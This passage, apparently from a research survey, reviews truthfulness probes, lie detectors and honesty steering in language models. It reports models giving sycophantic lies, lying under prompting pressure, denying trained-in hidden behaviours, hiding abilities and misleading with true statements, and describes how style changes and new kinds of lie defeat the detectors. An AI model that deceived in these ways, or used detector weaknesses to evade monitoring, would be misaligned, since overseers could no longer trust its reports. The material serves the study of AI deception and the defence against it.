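Azaria and Mitchell suggest three reasons why a model might write a false answer that a classifier can then detect from the model's hidden states alone. First, the model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is hard to finish the sentence truthfully, and GPT-4 went on to wrongly call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet. A probe at the end of the sentence reads a hidden state computed from the whole sentence, which wasn't available when the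 model chose the earlier words. Second, a false answer can be the most probable wording when the true answer's probability is split among many wordings. Third, random sampling sometimes picks a bad token.

A more dramatic explanation is that the model represents the right answer and states another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined how often probe and output disagree in this way. They compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on three sets of questions that had two options each, and sorted the disagreements into three types:

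- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks, because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output does better on some questions and the probe on others.

The accuracies for GPT-J show how much the gain varied.

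| Questions | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Confident disagreements were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many in which the probe was wrong. On CREAK, the output was no more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

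They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions, but don't quantify how much. Calibration and accuracy can improve together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model answers "yes" to 100 yes-or-no questions with a probability of 0.9 each time and is right 50 times. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.55 to each answer it chooses, and is right 55 times, is five percentage points more accurate and far better calibrated. Its answers are still only slightly better than chance, so its benefit is that a reader who sees the 0.55 can tell that the answer needs checking.

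The probes also had an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because they had trained on labelled examples and the models hadn't. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

In a newer comparison, *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also gave labelled examples only to the probe. They used a difference of means from 50 labelled questions to choose among multiple-choice options, and reported gains over the models' token probabilities of up to 32 points on factual tests and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more sceptical conclusion.

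Orgad and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models encode knowledge their outputs don't show. They used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. In a similar test on reasoning models, Xi and colleagues found that the probe did about as well as taking the most common answer. Their probe used the token before the answer rather than the answer itself, which may explain part of the difference. Overall, probes are fairly good for estimating confidence but less dependable for improving answers.

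### Labels, access and refitting

A trained probe takes very little compute to run, since it multiplies one vector by another. Most of the effort goes into labelling its training data. Trivia questions come with answer keys, so another language model can grade the responses. Few requests for advice have an answer key, and Obeso and colleagues needed a strong closed model with web search to label about 25,000 samples. Those labels contain errors. In a sample of 50, a human annotator agreed with 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, and the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

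The probe also requires the hidden states each time it scores an answer, and it works for only one model, because position 2,000 in one model's hidden state is unrelated to position 2,000 in another's. Sampling settings can matter too. When Xi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 and selected their probes again, the best layer for Ministral moved from layer 20 to layer 24.

Labelled text is easier to reuse across models than probes are. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labelled text from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text. Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's answers through the other models, as if those models had written them, and the other models' probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Someone could therefore use an open-weight model to check text from a closed one. But probes on larger models did better, and all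 the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because small models don't know some of the facts that larger ones get right.

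## What a truthfulness probe detects: truth, belief or something else

Researchers often treat a probe that tells true statements from false ones as a way to read what a model believes. That inference has several premises:

1. A probe can separate true statements from false ones by their hidden states.
2. The difference comes from the language model's computation and not from the probe's own training.
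3. The probe responds to truth, and not to something that happens to go with truth in the training set.
4. The same probe works on other subjects, other kinds of sentence and real conversations.
5. The model uses what the probe reads when it chooses its words.

If all these conditions hold, it is reasonable to call the probe's reading a belief, and to suspect a lie when the model writes something the probe marks as false. Using the reading as a confidence score requires less, because a probe that only detected widely accepted claims could still help a reader decide which answers to check, as long as such claims are usually true.

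Probes clearly separate true from false statements on simple datasets, a premise much easier to establish than the remaining ones. A control experiment shows that the probes don't create the difference themselves. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements were between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four kinds of probe reached 1.0 with the model's real weights.

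### Negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model with 60 layers, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table gives accuracy by layer. For the "extra training" columns, they also trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test sentences and on negated sentences about the other topic.

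| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would be, because it suggests that the probe detects something that negation turns around. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product t·p is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France". It shows whether the sentence pairs Paris with the right country, whatever the "not" does to the meaning. Suppose the hidden state contains both t and t·p, and the probe gives them weights a and b:

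score = a·t + b·t·p = (a + b·p)·t

The probe's score is (a + b)·t on affirmative sentences and (a − b)·t on negated ones. Training on affirmative sentences alone therefore can't distinguish a from b, and if b is larger than a, the probe classifies true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. Bao and colleagues instead attribute such failures to the model, arguing that weaker models represent truth inconsistently and that simple probes work once the model is good enough. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its post-trained version. The type of probe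 hardly mattered in the more capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as successful transfer, and this is a low threshold.

What a probe detects also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that negation flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the direction that negation does not affect explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the second explained more.

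Bao and colleagues read layers 12 and 13 of their 8-billion-parameter models, so their mixed result on those models may partly reflect a half-finished computation. This can't explain the failures on LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann used its last few layers. Those failures plausibly occurred because the model is weaker, although their probe, a small neural network with several layers, may also have overfitted.

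### What else coincides with truth

Passing the negation test rules out only one of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers have to train probes on settled, unambiguous claims, where many other properties coincide with truth. The true claims may also be the ones that are easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners or accepted by scientists. High accuracy on such a dataset can't show whether the probe detects truth or one of these other properties.

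"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for calling a representation a belief, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the truth judgements read from the representation to be mostly right on claims the model should know. Coherence requires those judgements to respect logic and meaning, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same judgement as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. A researcher could test for use by pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and checking whether the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

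None of the four criteria is enough alone. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, relies on a form of coherence. But a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent, because people who accept a claim usually reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four, but they reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. They point out that humans came to track truth in some areas even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

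*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether truth probes detect popular opinion instead of truth, using false claims that people in earlier eras believed. The direction that separated those claims from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's direction, which is evidence against truth probes detecting whatever people have commonly asserted. Present-day consensus is harder to rule out because it matches the labels on almost every training set. Marks and Tegmark's results with probes for likely text show that truth probes can't be detecting only likely wording, but the role-playing study acknowledges that its own probes may track likelihood or coherence.

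A model's beliefs can also be false. If a model has learned the misconception that antibiotics cure colds, a good belief probe should give the person asking a confident reading that the claim is true. This would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that detectors fail on wrongly recalled facts.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual lies

The broadest test of whether one probe works everywhere comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Llama 3.3 70B for the main experiments and built datasets for five kinds of truth:

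| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is right |

The first four sets had about 1,200 statements each, half of them false, and the ethical set had 4,000. The probes were logistic regressions on a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply.

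Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions to find its own answers, then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave up its own answer to agree with the user. In the honest comparison, the same expert preferred the model's own answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

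For expectation-inverted lies, the study prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expected falsehoods, so the study counted true statements as lies. This is an odd use of "lie", but it separates a statement's truth from what the user expects.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, hide their abilities or play a role. But they almost completely failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, with AUROCs near 0.55.

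The two failures probably mean different things. A probe that detected only literal truth would rank the expectation-inverted statements backwards and score close to 0, while one that detected only whether a statement met the user's expectations would score close to 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither case and suggests that the instruction to play a dishonest person interferes with the probe. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. On sycophantic lies, a score near 0.55 means that the probe can barely distinguish answers for which the model abandoned its own view from answers it would have given anyway.

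When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth, because it has to mark true statements as lies when they come from the pretend dishonest person. It may combine several features that together cover all the cases. They tested it on new examples of the kinds of lie it had trained on, so the results don't show that it would catch an unfamiliar kind. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

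To find out how many such directions there are, they removed each one after finding it. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the step is

h ← h − (v·h)v

Once a direction is removed, a new probe has to find a different one. The first five directions from joint training all worked well across the datasets. After removing these and others that several domains shared, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the rest. This is the "spectrum" of the title, and it explains how some researchers could find a general truth direction while others found only local ones. It also makes belief harder to read, because if two probes that passed every test disagree about a new question, their past success doesn't show which one gives the model's belief.

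The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they agree. Hidden states in this model have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 100. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the data vary along it, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A) × (w_B·Σw_B))

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites. Weighting by variance gives a similarity of 0.995, because the probes differ only on a number that hardly changes, so they would classify almost every statement alike. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Reports of nearly perpendicular truth directions,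 including the one for historical beliefs, are therefore weak evidence unless they include a test of transfer.

Post-training seems to be part of why probes miss sycophancy. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70B and 8B pretrained Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed the same shift only when the probes had stronger penalties on large weights.

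Ying and colleagues also tested whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama uses truth directions, by adding them to the model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction separates honest from dishonest replies well, but it seems to play at most a small role in the model's choice of words.

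### Harder statements, longer conversations, other styles

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that were gradually harder to check. Probes trained on single facts about cities handled negation and pairs of facts, but failed on statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so in some cases the models may not have had a correct judgement for the probe to detect. The results still matter in practice because a lot of advice depends on small calculations, such as whether several doses add up to more than the daily limit.

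Most of these tests use isolated sentences. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed 5,202 true and false statements in scripted conversations and ran them through two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the false statement, but very poorly when small talk followed it. The probes read the last token, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspect that by then the model's attention had moved away from the falsehood.

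To fix this, they ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking whether it contained a lie, which greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. Even an irrelevant request to count letters helped somewhat, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. The method isn't ready for use on a single conversation, because they first subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic. Reading the hidden state at the answer itself, as Orgad and colleagues did, should avoid some of the problem.

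A probe's reading can also change when the user speaks again. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged to later turns. The probe's readings moved with the answer that the model kept. The model's belief may have changed in response to the conversation. A simpler possibility, which *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises in discussing a guessing-game experiment, is that new input produces a new internal state, which can give a different reading even if no earlier belief has changed.

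A change in writing style can make a probe no better than chance. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied post-trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers, and the probes read the last token of the reply. On data like their training data, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then tested them on eight writing styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion one. New probes trained on four of the styles scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

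The information was therefore present in both models, and the original probes had relied on features of a neutral style. The probes seem to have detected the instruction to lie more than the falsehood of the reply. The models sometimes answered correctly despite that instruction, so 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, yet AUROC stayed near 1.

Kumar also rules out a simple link with uncertainty, since removing the part of the probe's score that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. The claim that deception has no single direction needs more care, because part of the evidence for it is weak. The largest principal component, the direction along which the hidden states vary most, gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, but an ordinary linear probe also uses one direction and was almost perfect on familiar data. The stronger evidence is that probes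 trained on one type of deception failed on others, even after Kumar allowed for differences in the best layer.

Choosing components more carefully can improve transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML 2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B transferred to three new deception datasets when they used only a few principal components of the training data. With the right components, these probes nearly matched probes trained on the new datasets.

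The difficult part is finding the right components without labels from the new dataset. The researchers had a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and judge whether they suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible selection of components on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on a test about hiding abilities. The components that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* instead trains separate probes for types of deception such as concealment and exaggeration, which raised detection accuracy by 20% on average over ten scenarios.

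### Detecting lies

A lie detector has to show that a model represents one thing and writes another. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. In the best-known result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies.

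Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, models were prompted to lie about trivia that they answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the second, versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models were trained to have a hidden behaviour, which they denied when asked. One version, for example, assumed that every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

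It is difficult to prove that such a model believes what it denies. A fine-tuned model may have learned to produce a false sentence without representing anything to the contrary, and then there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning and in tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, when a user who hadn't mentioned gender asked for a French translation about a trip to the bakery, the model used feminine verb forms. In such tests, the models based on the newer Qwen acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time. This check is itself a way of detecting lies, so researchers can validate a detector only on lies they can already expose by other means.

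The table compares three detectors on both kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
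| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, though its AUROC fell to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the threshold, set on ordinary text, no longer suited the new data. A probe's confidence score could fail in the same way, becoming badly calibrated while keeping some discrimination.

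A language model that read both the reasoning and the reply had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this method, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

A probe for the truth of each sentence isn't designed to catch deception that contains no false statements. If an adviser is asked whether a supplement works and replies that it "has been on sale for thirty years", the reply may be true but it is misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-weight models can reliably mislead with statements that aren't false.

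### Do smaller models have weaker truth directions?

The negation test by Bao and colleagues is some of the best evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The affirmative and negated sentences covered the same facts, so a gap between the two can't come simply from a small model not knowing those facts. The comparison still doesn't separate model size from model generation, since Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger but older Llama 2 13B.

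*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) also found stronger truth signals in the feed-forward parts of larger models within the same family. But it measured success on question-answering tests, where larger models also know more of the answers. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) used a probe to predict how often models would solve maths problems and found that the probe's calibration improved steadily with model size.

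The failures on unusual lies don't follow this pattern as clearly. Ying and colleagues found much the same successes and failures in the 8-billion-parameter Llama as in the 70-billion one. In Kumar's tests, the largest Gemma model had the most fragile probes. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data, since more varied data removed the difference, but tested this only on the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the failures they found on counting and arithmetic may not carry over to larger ones.

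Cooney and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering 31 open-weight models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four of their detectors worked better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They didn't test whether this also holds for trained lies. They measured capability by a general index of benchmark performance instead of by size. On that index, Qwen 3.5 2B, when it reasons before answering, ranks above Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in much of the earlier research on lie detection. A recent small model may therefore have clearer truth directions than its size suggests, and results from small models of 2023 or 2024 are weak evidence against this.

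## Steering a model toward honest answers

Steering changes the hidden states as the model generates text, so unlike a truthfulness probe, it can change the answer. The two methods often use the same kind of direction in the hidden states.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, is one of the simplest methods. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They run each question through the model twice, ending with a different answer letter each time, and save the hidden state at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over the dataset D:

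v = (1/|D|) × Σ_(q in D) [h_ℓ(q, c⁺) − h_ℓ(q, c⁻)]

Here q is a question, c⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and c⁻ is the other letter. The two texts in a pair differ only in that letter, so the topic and wording of the question largely cancel out. The difference between "A" and "B" also cancels out if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. When the model answers a new question, the software adds αv to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. In one test, a user told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With α = 2 on the sycophancy vector, the model called this a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat.

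Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, makes smaller changes in more places. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, work on attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. They train a truthfulness probe on the output of every head and select the K heads with the most accurate probes. In LLaMA 7B, many heads gave probes no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. During generation, the software shifts the selected heads' outputs at each new token. Leaving out the feed-forward network, the formula is

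h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + Σ_k Q_k (a_k + α σ_k θ_k)

The vector a_k is the output of head k, and the matrix Q_k maps it to the dimension of the hidden state. For the top K heads, the direction θ_k has length 1 and is usually the difference between the head's mean outputs on true and false answers. For all other heads, θ_k is zero. σ_k is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ_k, so α sets how many standard deviations the output moves. If σ_k is 0.2 and α is 4, the output moves by 0.8 along θ_k.

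Researchers choose the strength by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α at 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions, and found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. They kept α small because larger values made the text worse. Li and colleagues tried different values of K and α, and measured how far each setting moved the model's predictions on ordinary web text. They advise a higher α for users who are especially worried about false answers, and a lower one for users who also need helpful replies. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses only strengths at which no sampled text repeats itself too much or has a perplexity under the unsteered model more than 20% above normal.

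The source of the hidden states also matters. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors (steering directions for character traits) built vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in small open models by averaging hidden states over text that displayed the trait. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A steered reply counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% for averages over the prompt and an answer showing the behaviour, and 19.8% for averages over the answer alone. Steering with the hidden state from just before a behaviour apparently works better than steering with hidden states from text that already contains it. The paper didn't test honesty,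 although one task was to make the models give wrong or nonsensical answers.

### What "more truthful" meant in 2023

Li and colleagues tested ITI on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. In their best-known result, ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early post-trained version of LLaMA 7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks.

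They also found that in LLaMA 7B, probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, and took this as a sign of knowledge that the model wasn't using. That comparison favours the probe, which judged answers that people had supplied. About 56% of those answers were false, so calling every answer false would have been right 56% of the time. The model had to write its own answers, so it had no similar baseline.

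Steering can raise a model's truthfulness score without making the model use more of its knowledge. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful because it makes no false claim. If a model wrongly answers "Yes" to the antibiotics question, steering it to "No" or to "I have no comment" would raise the score equally, but only "No" helps the person asking. The benchmark therefore also scores whether each answer is informative, and its main measure combines the two scores. Li and colleagues reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as steering gets stronger.

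*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the 2023 methods on six post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported the two scores separately. The table gives the shares of all answers for Llama 2 7B, the model on which ITI did worst. IDEEA is the paper's own method. Spectral editing is an older alternative that uses projections to keep the parts of a hidden state most associated with true answers and remove those associated with false ones.

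| Method | False | Uninformative | Refusals (included in uninformative) | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.3% | 37.0% | 36.5% | 56.7% |
| ITI | 4.3% | 45.1% | 30.6% | 50.9% |
| CAA | 7.6% | 17.0% | 15.4% | 75.7% |
| Spectral editing | 1.8% | 10.9% | 7.6% | 87.3% |
| IDEEA | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 78.5% |

ITI reduced false answers by two percentage points, but it also reduced useful answers by about six. Refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5% to 30.6%, while other uninformative answers rose from 0.5% to 14.5%. These figures don't quite fit Wang and colleagues' description of the result as a collapse into refusals. ITI did better elsewhere, raising the share of true and informative answers on four of the six models.

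Wang and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from using one direction for every question. Truthful answers include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, which may occupy different regions of a head's outputs. Steering towards their average can make the model give whichever kind of truthful answer it produces most readily. IDEEA divides the true examples for each head into two to six clusters, and does the same for the false ones. It then pairs each false cluster with a true one so that the directions between them are as similar as possible. At each token, the version in the table uses the direction that best matches the head's current output.

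Averaged over the six models, 87% of answers were truthful without steering, 90% with ITI and 90% with IDEEA. The shares of informative answers were 73%, 76% and 85%, respectively. IDEEA therefore improved on ITI only by giving more informative answers, which is useful but is not the same as making fewer false claims. Neither method could reduce false claims much, because the unsteered models were already truthful 82% to 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues put six worked examples in each prompt and used newer automatic judges, so better models don't fully explain the contrast with Alpaca's 32.5%.

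IDEEA's lead over spectral editing also depends on one model. Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA raised the share of true and informative answers by an average of 34.2% relative to no steering, compared with 17.4% for spectral editing. Much of IDEEA's average gain comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where the share doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. On the other five models, the average gains are about 20% for IDEEA and 21% for spectral editing. The steering directions also came from other TruthfulQA questions, so these gains may not carry over to errors unrelated to popular misconceptions.

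### Steering against instructions to lie

Steering might be more useful when a model lies under pressure, because the model has already shown that it can give the honest answer. Leading models often lied under pressure in the tests by Ren and colleagues.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering toward honesty on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each system prompt gave the model a role and a specific failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it either to report the failure truthfully or to deflect. A user affected by the failure then asked about it. Leaving out the failure counted as dishonest. They built the steering direction from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

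Adding the same vector at every token has a drawback that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out for CAA: it takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. Herbster and colleagues therefore compared fixed steering with two selective methods. Both measure a token's position along the honesty direction, ρ = h·v̂, where v̂ has length 1, and act only if ρ is below a boundary m that separates honest from dishonest examples. One moves the token to a target position s:

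h ← h + (s − ρ)v̂

The other reflects it across the boundary, with α = 1 giving an exact mirror image:

h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose dishonest replies average 1 along the direction, honest ones average 5, and the boundary is at 3. Fixed steering adds 4, the distance between the averages, and the target is 5.

| Position before steering | Fixed steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
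| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Fixed steering pushes a token that was already at 6 far beyond anything typical of honest text, while both selective methods leave it alone.

Under the dishonest system prompts, the three methods brought honesty scores to between 62 and 77 out of 100, as judged by another language model. They differed more in their side effects. Fixed steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made longer conversations repetitive. The mirror method preserved ability best. The target method lowered it in Llama, because many ordinary prompts produced hidden states near or below the honesty boundary, and the method changed them needlessly.

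On MASK, the test by Ren and colleagues, the target method raised Llama's share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. The target method also did more damage to general ability.

The same direction, taken from the original model, also worked on a version that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. With the target method, that version's MASK score rose from 46.2% to 79.4%. In another test, an investigator tried to discover behaviours that researchers had trained models to hide. It succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with these methods, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. Steering also made models lose more often as impostors in a game of deception, but this is weaker evidence because steering could simply have made them worse players.

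In the code-review scenarios, the system prompt included the information the model was supposed to disclose, so these tests measure whether steering makes a model reveal information it has. A similar case would be an assistant that a seller has told to hide a product's defects. The results don't show that steering makes a model's factual answers more accurate.

### Keeping one setting for every prompt

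Researchers can tune the steering strength for each test, but someone who deploys a steered model to give advice has to choose a strength before knowing what people will ask. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this situation by choosing one strength for each method on calibration data, then holding it fixed while measuring control over the target behaviour, general ability and robustness to changes in the prompt. The table gives the share of multiple-choice hallucination questions on which each model picked the option the steering was meant to favour.

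| Model | No steering | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 56% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | 72% | 88% | 78% |

CAA gained 26 points on one Llama model and nothing on a larger one in the same family, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another. Changing the prompt also weakened steering on Llama 2 7B. Adding a role or using a different template lowered the average probability of the target answer by 6 to 15 percentage points, from 0.78 for CAA and 0.83 for ITI. Encoding the questions in Base64, which replaces ordinary text with a string of letters and digits, lowered it to about 0.49. Choosing between two options at random would give about the same value, so the models may simply have been unable to read the encoded questions.

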